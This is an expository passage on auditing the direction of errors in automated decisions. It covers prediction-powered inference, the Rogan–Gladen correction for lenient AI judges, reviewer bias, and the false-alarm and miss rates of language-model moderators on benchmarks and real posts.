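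The method doesn't make the estimate of the lean itself any more precise. Its margin is still $0.98, the same as an auditor would get from the signed errors alone, and running the system on ten million claims wouldn't change that. The method works however inaccurate the system is and whatever pattern its errors follow, provided that the audit is random (or correctly weighted) and the system hasn't learned from the audited cases. If B's operator retrained the system on the 400 reviewed claims and then computed the correction from those same claims, the errors would look smaller than they are on other claims. The formula for an average is called the difference estimator, and survey statisticians knew it long before language models existed.

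### Predicting the errors with another model

The same method can estimate the lean, which is also an average, in this case of signed errors. A second model, perhaps a language model that rereads each claim, roughly predicts the signed error for each of the million claims. The audit then measures how far those predictions are from the signed errors the reviewers found.

B overpays 35,000 of its million claims and underpays 5,000. Suppose the second model flags 40,000 claims as $50 overpayments, of which 28,000 are overpayments and 12,000 were paid correctly. Using its flags alone would give a lean of +$2.00, which is too high. In a random audit, the signed error minus the predicted error averages −$0.50, and adding this correction brings the estimate to +$1.50. These differences have a standard deviation of $7.73, compared with $9.89 for the signed errors themselves. With 400 audited claims,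 using the second model therefore reduces the margin of error from $0.97 to $0.76, despite the model's own lean and thousands of mistakes. Without the model, reaching that margin would require auditing about 650 claims.

Giving the second model less than full weight works better still. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a tuned version called PPI++:

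estimate = audit average + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction over the audited cases)

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. In the claims example, the best λ is about 0.70, which reduces the margin to $0.70, the same as auditing about 770 claims would give. If the predictions were worthless, the best λ would be zero and the auditor would have the ordinary audit.

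How much the predictions help depends on their quality. Farahat simulated audits of the machine-labelled job postings, treating the employers' own entries as the truth. With a proportional design, the corrected pay estimate using the language model's labels was no more precise than the estimate from the audit alone. Adding a rule that marked a posting as remote if its location was just "United States" raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%. With the improved labels, the corrected estimate's standard deviation was about a quarter smaller than that of the audit-only estimate, a gain that would otherwise require an audit 1.8 times as large.

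### Regressions on machine labels

Researchers often put machine labels into a regression instead of counting them. Knowing the overall lean isn't enough there, because errors distort a slope when they occur more often alongside particular values of the other variables. Egami and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 called design-based supervised learning. It gives each case a corrected value, which for an unaudited case is just the machine's label. For an audited case it is

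corrected value = machine label + (reference answer − machine label) / π

where π is the probability that the audit would select the case. Suppose the auditor checks one case in ten and finds a label of 0 that should be 1. The corrected value is 10, which is absurd for a single case, but it stands in for about nine similar mistakes that nobody checked. The corrected values are therefore right on average for every type of case, and the researcher runs the regression on them. As with prediction-powered inference, the method's validity comes from the known audit probabilities and needs no theory of how the model errs.

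This kind of correction can greatly reduce statistical power. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Without correction, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Corrections of this kind, including design-based supervised learning, brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. If a corrected regression finds no effect, the reason may be that it used too few reference answers.

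Farahat's November 2026 study shows how a first round of audits can direct the next one. It applies a similar weighted correction to a label used as a predictor, in a regression of pay on remote work. With the language model's labels, the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs was 0.086 log points, or about 9%. After readers who could not see the salaries audited 650 postings, the corrected estimate was about 0.14, or 15%. Remote postings that the model missed accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval 57% to 99%). The first 350 audited postings had already given a 91% estimate, so the next audits should have focused on postings the model had not labelled remote.

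The number of misses explains only part of this. Within groups of comparable postings, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it found. The model found jobs when a short posting announced remote work at the top, and missed them when a long posting mentioned it only once. The long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Farahat then kept the number of misses in each group but reassigned them at random among the remote postings. With the employers' entries as the standard, this raised the estimated pay gap from 0.086 to 0.128, compared with a true gap of 0.150. About two thirds of the bias therefore came from which jobs the model missed.

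Which cases to audit next depends on the labels. Once Farahat added the location rule, misses accounted for only about half the bias, and the procedure divided the next audits between flagged and unflagged postings. In synthetic data with random errors and many false alarms, a first round of 400 cases contained only four misses and was inconclusive, but a round of 1,500 correctly directed the next audits to flagged cases. An auditor who wants the overall lean rather than a slope needs only the number and size of the errors on each side. For these postings, that calls for the same audits, because the blind reading implied about 21 misses for every false alarm.

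### AI judges and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other systems, and these AI judges often lean towards approval. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which judges correctly rejected fewer than 25% of bad answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), the smallest of the seven models tested accepted 79% of wrong answers and rejected 12% of right ones. At those rates, if 49% of the answers in a sample were right, the model would accept about 83%, a lean of 34 points.

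If an auditor knows a judge's error rates, an older formula can undo the lean. With f and m again as the false-alarm and miss rates (here, the shares of wrong answers accepted and of right answers rejected), the measured rate is

measured rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

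true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the judge in Lee and colleagues, with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the corrected rate is (measured rate − 0.3) / 0.6. A score of 60% becomes 50%, and a score of 84% becomes 90%. A score of 75%, where this judge's bias changes sign, stays the same. The lean is the measured rate minus the corrected rate, which is +10 points in the first case and −6 in the second.

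The formula's main advantage is that it can still work when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the auditor calibrates this judge on answers that are right half the time and finds a lean of +10 points. The judge then gives a new model a score of 84%, when the model is actually right 90% of the time. Subtracting the old lean gives 74%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected score. Rogan–Gladen gives 90%, provided that f and m are the same for the new answers. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the reviewed answers come from a different distribution than the ones being scored.

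Both error rates have to be estimated from reviewed cases, f using only wrong answers and m using only right ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula weights the uncertainty in f by the share of wrong answers and the uncertainty in m by the share of right ones. When only 10% of answers are right, the best allocation of a fixed number of reviews for this judge puts about 93% of them on wrong answers. These quantities are unknown at the start, so the paper's procedure begins with about ten reviewed answers of each kind and uses them to allocate the remaining reviews.

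When the auditor can review a random sample of the cases being scored, prediction-powered estimates have lower variance than Rogan–Gladen estimates, which Chen and colleagues prove is always true in large samples. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to Lee and colleagues' judge, assuming a true rate of 50%, 200 randomly reviewed answers and a very large number of unreviewed ones.

| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
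|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 |
| Reviewers' answers alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.5 |

With this judge, Rogan–Gladen gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. It is worth using mainly when the reviewed cases come from a different source and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates carry over.

### When the correction fails

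The divisor in the formula, 1 − f − m, is called Youden's J. It is the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' judge has a J of 0.6, while the small model that accepted 79% of wrong answers has a J of 0.09. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate, and the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J².

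Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can reverse a comparison. Two AI judges graded two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Gemma trailed by 12.7 and 11.5 points in their raw scores. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and neither interval was close to zero.

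Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the estimates too imprecise to be informative. For one judge, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's advantage, putting it at about 14 or 15 points, and for one judge its interval excluded the true figure. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, the judges' J was moderate and did not differ detectably between the models. The shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

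An auditor risks the same mistake when estimating a lean between groups. If a judge reads claims from one hospital less reliably than claims from another, pooling the error rates can create a false difference between the hospitals or hide a real one. Each group therefore needs its own reviewed cases, which removes much of the saving from reusing error rates.

The correction fails when an automatic check flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand, using test conversations they had made deliberately difficult. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a measured rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is −f, so the estimated defect rate is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a measured rate of 10% could imply a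 true rate of 29% to 56%. That range is only illustrative, because it rests on an assumed false-alarm rate and on a catch rate measured for recurring patterns of defects, not for individual turns.

Most of the failure came from how the developers had connected the parts. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate also ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule. A prediction-powered estimate would still work here. Every automatic decision is a pass, so the correction is the defect rate that reviewers find in a random sample.

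### When the reviewers lean too

So far the reference answer has stood for the truth. Let s be the system's decision, r the reviewer's answer and t the correct answer, which nobody observes directly. The signed error that an audit records is

s − r = (s − t) − (r − t)

Averaging over all cases gives

measured lean = true lean − reviewer's lean

An audit can therefore produce the same result for very different reasons.

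| True lean per claim | Reviewer's lean | Measured lean |
|---|---|---|
| +$1.50 | $0 | +$1.50 |
| +$1.50 | +$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| +$1.50 | +$1.50 | $0 |
| $0 | −$1.50 | +$1.50 |

An audit can't detect a lean that the system and the reviewers share, and a larger audit only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit, because it adjusts the system's total to match what the reviewers would have paid. The system and reviewers are most likely to share a lean when both follow the same manual, or when developers trained the system on the reviewers' past decisions. In the latter case, the system may reproduce the reviewers' habits so closely that its measured lean is zero. Insurers and Medicare officials have had a related dispute over whether errors in the unaudited records behind a payment baseline should offset errors found in an audit.

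Random mistakes by reviewers do much less harm. If they average zero, have a standard deviation of $5 and are unrelated to the system's errors, the margin of error for 400 claims grows from $0.98 to $1.10, and the estimate stays centred on the true lean. If a reviewer leans by the same amount for two groups, that lean cancels out when the groups are compared, so an audit can measure the difference between the groups' leans correctly even if its estimate for each group is wrong.

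Reviewer errors are a particular problem in yes/no decisions about rare events. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, and reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of harmless posts and miss 10% of violations. By the formula for yes/no decisions, the reviewers lean by +0.89 percentage points, so they report a violation rate of 1.89%. Judged against their answers, a perfect system would appear to miss just over half the violations, because that share of the posts they condemned is harmless.

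Existing records can also be faulty references. In Farahat's data, 12% of the postings that the model labelled remote looked like false alarms when checked against the employers' entries. Judging by the text, 86% of these were remote jobs whose employers hadn't ticked the box. The entries also exaggerated the model's misses. Of the remote jobs it seemed to have missed, only about 27% were described as remote in the text, and 51% had text that didn't describe the working arrangement.

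### Blind review, second reviewers and adjudication

Reviewers who can see the system's decision may give answers closer to it. If they retain 40% of each error on average, their lean is 40% of the system's, and the audit measures only $0.90 of System B's $1.50 lean. Hiding the decision removes this effect. Hiding the later outcome also matters, because knowing the outcome can influence what the reviewer thinks the correct answer was.

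Farahat's audit gives some evidence of that influence. A person first read 200 postings with the salary visible and later reread them without it. The person's "remote" calls rose with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes ran from 0.01 to 0.18, so this is suggestive at most. A language model reading the same postings both ways showed no such effect. Blinding can also remove evidence that reviewers need. The first blind version removed every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6% to 12% of postings this also removed the words that described the job as remote. Masking only the amounts solved the problem. Blinding does not correct a lean that reviewers already have.

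A second reviewer who works independently can reveal part of that lean. The difference between two reviewers' average answers on the same cases is the difference between their leans. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the AI judge's scores. The annotators agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements went in the same direction. The sign test gives a p-value of 7%, so the imbalance could be due to chance, but a 7.5-point gap in the measured defect rate would matter a great deal if either annotator were used as the reference. Even if both had found 9, they could still have shared a lean, because the comparison can't detect defects that both overlook.

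For this reason, the second reviewer should have different training, incentives and sources of information where possible. A language model can be the second reviewer, but it may repeat the errors of the system being audited, particularly if the two are closely related. Farahat had a person check 38 random postings that the AI reader had called on-site or uninformative, and the person overturned none of the calls that affected remote status. By the rule of three, up to about 8% of such calls could still be wrong.

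Someone then has to resolve the disagreements between readers. Farahat's two readers initially agreed on 67% to 73% of postings, mostly because they differed on how to classify hybrid work, optional remote work and field jobs. One written rule settled these cases, which makes the standard consistent and open to criticism, but the rule can lean too. For example, the human labels behind another classifier in the study counted any job with one day a week at home as remote, which makes a system that is cautious about labeling jobs remote appear to undercount them.

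The choice of cases to adjudicate can itself introduce a lean. If adjudicators reopen only cases where system and reviewer disagree, they never see the mistakes that both made. Suppose the reviewers accept 10,000 of System B's 35,000 overpayments and judge everything else correctly. Adjudication confirms the 25,000 overpayments and 5,000 underpayments in dispute, and the measured lean stays at +$1.00 when the truth is +$1.50. Reopening a random sample of agreed cases would expose the shared mistakes. Asking an adjudicator only to challenge reported errors is also one-sided, because it can lower the count by removing false reports but can't raise it by adding errors that nobody reported. In another of Zhang and colleagues' batches, a sceptical checker confirmed 85 of 147 suspected defects.

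### Estimating error rates without a trusted answer

Latent-class models, which go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, are designed to estimate error rates without reference answers. They treat the true answer as unknown and use several ratings of each case. If three reviewers err independently, a careless one will disagree with the other two more often than a careful one will. An analyst can use the frequency of each pattern of agreement to estimate the reviewers' error rates and the share of cases that are truly positive. The model would fit these patterns equally well with the true positives and true negatives swapped, so the analyst also has to assume that reviewers accept true positives more often than true negatives.

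The standard model's weak point is its assumption that repeated ratings are independent. If a judge makes the same mistake ten times, the model treats the agreement as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez asked seven language models to judge 250 answers ten times each, under three different prompts. On the half-right, half-wrong set of answers, repeated ratings of the same answer were so correlated that ten carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across both sets of answers, the standard model's 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate did not contain the human-labelled figure in any of 42 settings. The standard model also underestimated total error every time.

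Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, adds one parameter for this correlation and generally needs at least five ratings per case. On the balanced set, its intervals contained the human-labelled false-alarm rate in 90% of settings, partly because they were about twelve times as wide. On the harder set, they contained it in 57%. Most of the failures came from judges that did no better than chance, whereas the model assumes that judges do better than chance. In simulations with strongly correlated ratings, the model still underestimated the error rates.

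Trusted labels for even a few cases help considerably. When the researchers revealed the answers for 10% of cases, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points among judges that were better than chance. A real auditor would gain less, because the researchers chose the labelled cases to match the overall share of right answers, which an auditor couldn't do. Human reviewers who all follow the same faulty manual would also mislead such a model, by agreeing on every affected claim.

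### Bounding the reviewer's lean

An auditor who can't measure the reviewers' lean can still state how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

true lean = measured lean + reviewer's lean

System B's measured lean is +$1.50 with a margin of $0.98. If the auditor assumes that the reviewers lean by no more than $0.50 in either direction, the true lean lies between +$0.02 and +$2.98, which is barely enough to conclude that the system overpays. The auditor could no longer safely conclude this if the reviewers set payments more than $0.52 too low on average, which at $50 an error is a net of about four overly strict decisions among the 400. Auditing a hundred times as many claims would narrow the range only to between +$0.90 and +$2.10, because most of the remaining width comes from the assumption about the reviewers.

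Farahat similarly calculates the results twice to handle postings with no information about remote work. If those postings follow the employers' entries, 14.1% of all postings are remote. If none of them are remote, the share is 12.7%. The language model labelled 6.9% remote, so its lean is negative under both assumptions, at −7.2 and −5.8 points. The estimated pay gap barely changes, at 0.136 and 0.138. The two calculations cover only the uncertainty about postings with no remote-work information, not any mistakes in reading the others.

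The range assumed for the reviewers' lean should come from evidence where possible. A panel of senior experts could decide a random 100 of the 400 claims again, without seeing the earlier answers. Prediction-powered inference then applies again, with the reviewers' answers as the predictions and the panel's answers as the references. With the $5 of reviewer noise from before, the corrected estimate of B's lean has a margin of about $1.30, while the panel's 100 claims alone would give $1.96. The panel's own lean now replaces the reviewers' lean in the equation, and each further panel would only substitute its own, until someone with the authority to define which payments are correct does so.

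## The direction of errors on labelled test sets for moderation and text labelling

A labelled test set is a fixed collection of cases with published reference answers. Anyone with access to a system can run it on such a set, so test sets supply much of the public evidence about which way moderation systems err. A test set measures the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m, but not the prevalence p, because whoever builds the set decides how many harmful cases to include. The net lean, f − p × (f + m), depends on all three, so a test set can show how often a system errs on harmful and harmless cases without showing whether it will flag too many or too few in use.

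### False alarms and misses in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing benchmarks into one task, in which a model either flags a text as unsafe or doesn't. The benchmarks cover broad categories of harm, immoral acts, attempts to trick a chatbot, offensive dialogue, veiled attacks on groups, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, so that a model couldn't do well by flagging everything. The table shows seven of the models Hu tested. Its last three columns are calculated from Hu's error rates using the net-lean formula.

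| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Lean at 50% harmful (points) | Lean at 1% harmful (points) | Break-even prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | +38.6 | +83.9 | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | +15.1 | +39.8 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | +9.9 | +26.9 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | −5.5 | +14.7 | 37% |
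| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | −22.2 | +9.2 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | −4.9 | +9.4 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | −9.6 | +5.4 | 19% |

Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini differ by only two points in accuracy, but Gemma's errors are mostly false alarms and GPT-4.1 mini's are mostly misses. The extremes are Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B, which passes 54% of harmful ones. Most of these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures illustrate what the measure can reveal rather than how well the best current moderators perform.

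Hu also tested four guards, models trained specifically for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and some of the items it missed fall outside that policy.

A model's average can hide errors that run in opposite directions on different material. Mistral-7B over-flags overall, and on ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, it flagged 61% of harmless items and missed no harmful ones. But on BeaverTails, which covers a broad range of harms, it missed 38% of harmful items and flagged 22% of harmless ones. The direction of error can also depend on the prompt. Hu reran four models on three benchmarks with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped, and the direction reversed in four of the 12 combinations.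 On moral judgments, the swap cut the share of immoral acts OLMo missed from 80% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction reversed the direction only once. An operator therefore needs to test the exact prompt it will use.

### Why the direction reverses when harm is rare

Hu scores the direction of errors as the false-alarm rate (f) minus the miss rate (m). When half the test items are harmful, the net lean is (f − m)/2, which is half the score. GPT-5.4 mini scores −0.097, and Hu describes it as under-flagging.

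On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the same error rates would produce heavy over-flagging. Out of a million posts, 10,000 would be harmful, and the model would miss 1,940 of them. It would also flag about 96,000 of the 990,000 harmless posts. In total, it would flag about 104,000 posts, ten times the number that are harmful, and 12 out of every 13 flags would be wrong. False flags and misses would be equal in number at a prevalence of 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.194), or one third. Even OLMo-2-7B, which Hu calls a systematic under-flagger, would flag too many posts at any prevalence below 15%.

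Hu takes prevalence into account separately, with a formula for expected cost:

cost per item = (1 − p) × f + p × λ × m

Here λ is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. This formula adds the two kinds of error, whereas the lean subtracts one from the other, so the formula measures total harm rather than direction. Among the six general-purpose models that Hu compares, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total harm when no more than 5% of content is harmful. But when 5% is harmful and the two errors are weighted equally, its total harm is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for a moderator that flags nothing.

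In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) use the same measure with the opposite sign (misses minus false alarms) for models that detect hateful memes. GPT-5.1 had 22% false alarms and 17% misses, giving a score of −0.05, which they describe as relatively balanced. LLaVA-1.6, a small open model that they trained on the task, had 1% false alarms and 75% misses, giving a score of +0.74.

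If 1% of memes were hateful, GPT-5.1 would over-flag by about 22 points. LLaVA's lean would be within a point of zero, because its false alarms on 1% of the many harmless memes would roughly equal its misses on 75% of the few hateful ones. It would flag about the right number of memes but still not be a good moderator, because roughly four in five of those it flagged would be harmless. When Herrmann and colleagues trained and tested LLaVA on a narrower label, intolerance, its score improved to +0.42, with 9% false alarms and 52% misses, but at 1% prevalence that version would over-flag by more than 8 points.

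### Checking the reversal on real posts

These calculations assume that a benchmark's false-alarm rate applies to ordinary posts. The benchmark rate is probably too high, because benchmark designers choose harmless items that look harmful, while most real posts are easy to clear. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a check, using 1,000 posts drawn at random from the social network Bluesky. The researchers judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe under Bluesky's rules. They gave several models the full policy and reported each model's precision (the share of flagged posts that were unsafe) and recall (one minus the miss rate). Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged posts to unsafe posts.

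That ratio was 1.2 for Gemini 3.5, 1.4 for Qwen 3.5, 1.6 for Gemma 4 and 1.9 for GPT-5.6. All four over-flagged, but far less than expected from the Safety-Flag rates. The implied false-alarm rate was 3% to 4% for GPT-5.6 and about 1.5% for Gemini, and their miss rates were 42% and 33%. At these error rates, both models would have under-flagged on a balanced test set. Bluesky's own moderation service raised no false alarms in the sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts.

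The sample has only 27 unsafe posts, too few to establish the direction of error for every model. Gemini made about 15 false alarms and 9 misses, a difference that could be chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.3). GPT-5.6 made about three false alarms for every miss, which is too lopsided to be chance. The prompt again made a large difference, as adding detailed rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved the models' flagging rates.

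Other samples from the same study give a different impression. All four models had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% of which were unsafe. On 1,000 posts from verified organisations, no model flagged anything. An auditor who tested only on posts from such organisations might conclude that the models never over-flag.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, gives a similar warning about comparing systems across test sets. One of its sets is 44% harmful and the other is entirely harmful, so the second can't be used to measure false alarms. Detectors that flag broadly do well on sets with such a high share of harmful examples. In real user traffic, only a few percent of inputs were harmful. There, 11% of the alerts from one such detector, a small version of Qwen3Guard, were correct, compared with 78% for Bielik Guard, a narrower Polish detector.

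The mix of harms matters as well as their total. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each model's failure rate in a category by how often that category appears in real conversations. Models refused requests for sexual content and for violent or extremist content at comparable rates. After weighting, the estimated frequency of sexual content was about ten times that of violent or extremist content, because users asked for it far more often.

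When harm is rare, a small test set may not be enough to tell whether a classifier flags too much or too little. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study, used synthetic messages to test a commercial filter for platforms with young users. In English, the filter flagged 88.6% of harmful messages and 1.3% of harmless ones, and Tuzhykov concludes that it errs towards missing harm. That is true of the test set, but if only 1% of messages were harmful, a filter with the same rates would flag about 2.2% of all messages, more than twice the correct number.

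In one category, scams that trick people into sending a payment, the filter missed 15% of harmful messages and flagged none of about 115 harmless ones, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.2%. If 1% of messages are harmful, the lean (false alarms minus misses, as a share of all messages) could therefore be anywhere from −0.15 to +3.0 percentage points. Misses and false alarms would be equally common at a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this would take about 2,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Tuzhykov therefore reports cautious lower limits for precision at 1%, 5% and 10% prevalence alongside the test-set results.

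### Sending test cases through a live filter

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested a working system, AutoMod, the automated filter that the streaming site Twitch offers for live chat. Most tests instead run a model under the researchers' own prompt, which may differ from what a platform uses. The researchers opened streams that only they could see and used one account to post comments, another to record which appeared and a third to record which AutoMod blocked. They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level and sent over 107,000 comments from four hate-speech datasets.

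AutoMod blocked 22% of hateful comments and 16% of harmless ones, for an accuracy of 55%. Its break-even prevalence was 17%, meaning that if 17% of comments were hateful, it would miss as many hateful comments as it wrongly blocked harmless ones. But results differed so much between datasets that this average is a poor guide to real chat. On ToxiGen, AutoMod blocked 7% of hateful comments and 2% of harmless ones, for a break-even prevalence of 2%. On DynaHate, whose creators wrote examples to fool hate-speech classifiers, it blocked 41% of each kind, so its decisions did not distinguish hateful comments from harmless ones. If 5% of a channel's comments were hateful, AutoMod would under-flag at the ToxiGen rates and heavily over-flag at the DynaHate rates.

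Shukla and colleagues traced errors in both directions to AutoMod's reliance on slurs. They took 110 offensive comments that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had passed. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked every comment. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements containing sensitive phrases, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. It therefore tends to block comments that discuss abuse and to pass abusive comments that are politely worded.

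Some comments in the audit disappeared before reaching AutoMod, probably because Twitch had already filtered them, so AutoMod's figures don't describe the site's moderation as a whole. The tests also ended in January 2025, and the filter may have changed since. Such changes can easily go unnoticed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and recorded refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related passages rose substantially without any announcement. These refusals are not necessarily errors, but a similar shift in a moderation system would make its tested error rates out of date.

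### Errors in labels that researchers analyse

Researchers who label text by machine usually want to compare groups, so differences in lean between groups matter more to them than the overall lean. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated drug study. Half of 10,000 patients receive a new antibiotic, and an annotator reads each patient's notes for signs of a bad reaction. About 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have one, and a regression on the correct labels would estimate a treatment effect of 1.0. The leans in the table follow from these reaction rates and the error rates that Yang and Wang chose.

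| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Lean, treated (points) | Lean, untreated (points) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0 | +6 | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | −12.5 | −0.3 | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | −1.5 | −9 | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators distort the estimate in opposite directions, and both distort it more than the least accurate one, which flips labels at random. Random flipping still distorts the estimate because equal error rates produce unequal leans when reactions are more common in one group. The difference between the groups' leans is about 6 points for the random annotator, 8 for the one who misses reactions in untreated patients and 12 for the one who misses them in treated patients. The larger this difference, the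 further the estimate is from 1.0. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to make their point, so the simulation shows that accurate models can distort results but doesn't measure how often they do.

Their reanalyses of two published studies suggest that the problem is real. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The models that agreed most with the graders did not always come closest to the original effect. GPT-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the graders' scores, at 0.73, but gave a modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B gave the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65. Averaging the models' estimates would not have recovered the original result, because all eight fell below it.

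The other study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original labels, supplied by paid online workers, gave a difference of +0.24. Some models reproduced this, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave a negative difference. The workers' labels are a weaker reference than expert labels on such a subtle question. The reanalysis therefore shows that the conclusion depends on the labeller, but it does not establish which labeller was right.

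Earlier models showed the same pattern. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had marked each answer in 789 interviews for themes such as religious or secular aspirations. The ChatGPT model of the time agreed with them on 90.9% of labels but found most themes too often, partly because many were rare. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels and about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

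ChatGPT's errors also varied with interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, education and sex. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference had the opposite sign and was not significant. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels reached 96.9% accuracy, and their errors were related to interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 themes.

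### When the correct label is in dispute

The figures so far treat any departure from the reference label as an error, but people may reasonably disagree about the label. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) took models that did well on ordinary benchmark labels and tested them against three separate criteria for unsafe content. Under one criterion, the errors were mainly false alarms, which the paper attributes to models overreacting to surface features of the text. Under the other two, the direction of the errors depended on the dataset, and most models either missed unsafe cases or flagged too many.

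Herrmann and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from a widely used benchmark dataset whose original labels mark each meme as hateful or not. Of the memes they judged racist, 92% had originally been labelled hateful, compared with only 35% of those they judged politically intolerant. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would show no directional bias when measured against them, yet it would let through about two thirds of the politically intolerant memes. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the platform intends to prohibit.

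Reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, to express pride or solidarity, and the rest were derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, a lean of about +59 points. On Safety-Flag, its error rates had been nearly equal, at 13% false alarms and 11% misses. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so the audit measures only how well it transfers to social media.

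The other systems' agreement with the annotators was close to chance, and for the n-word it was usually below chance. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both with a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

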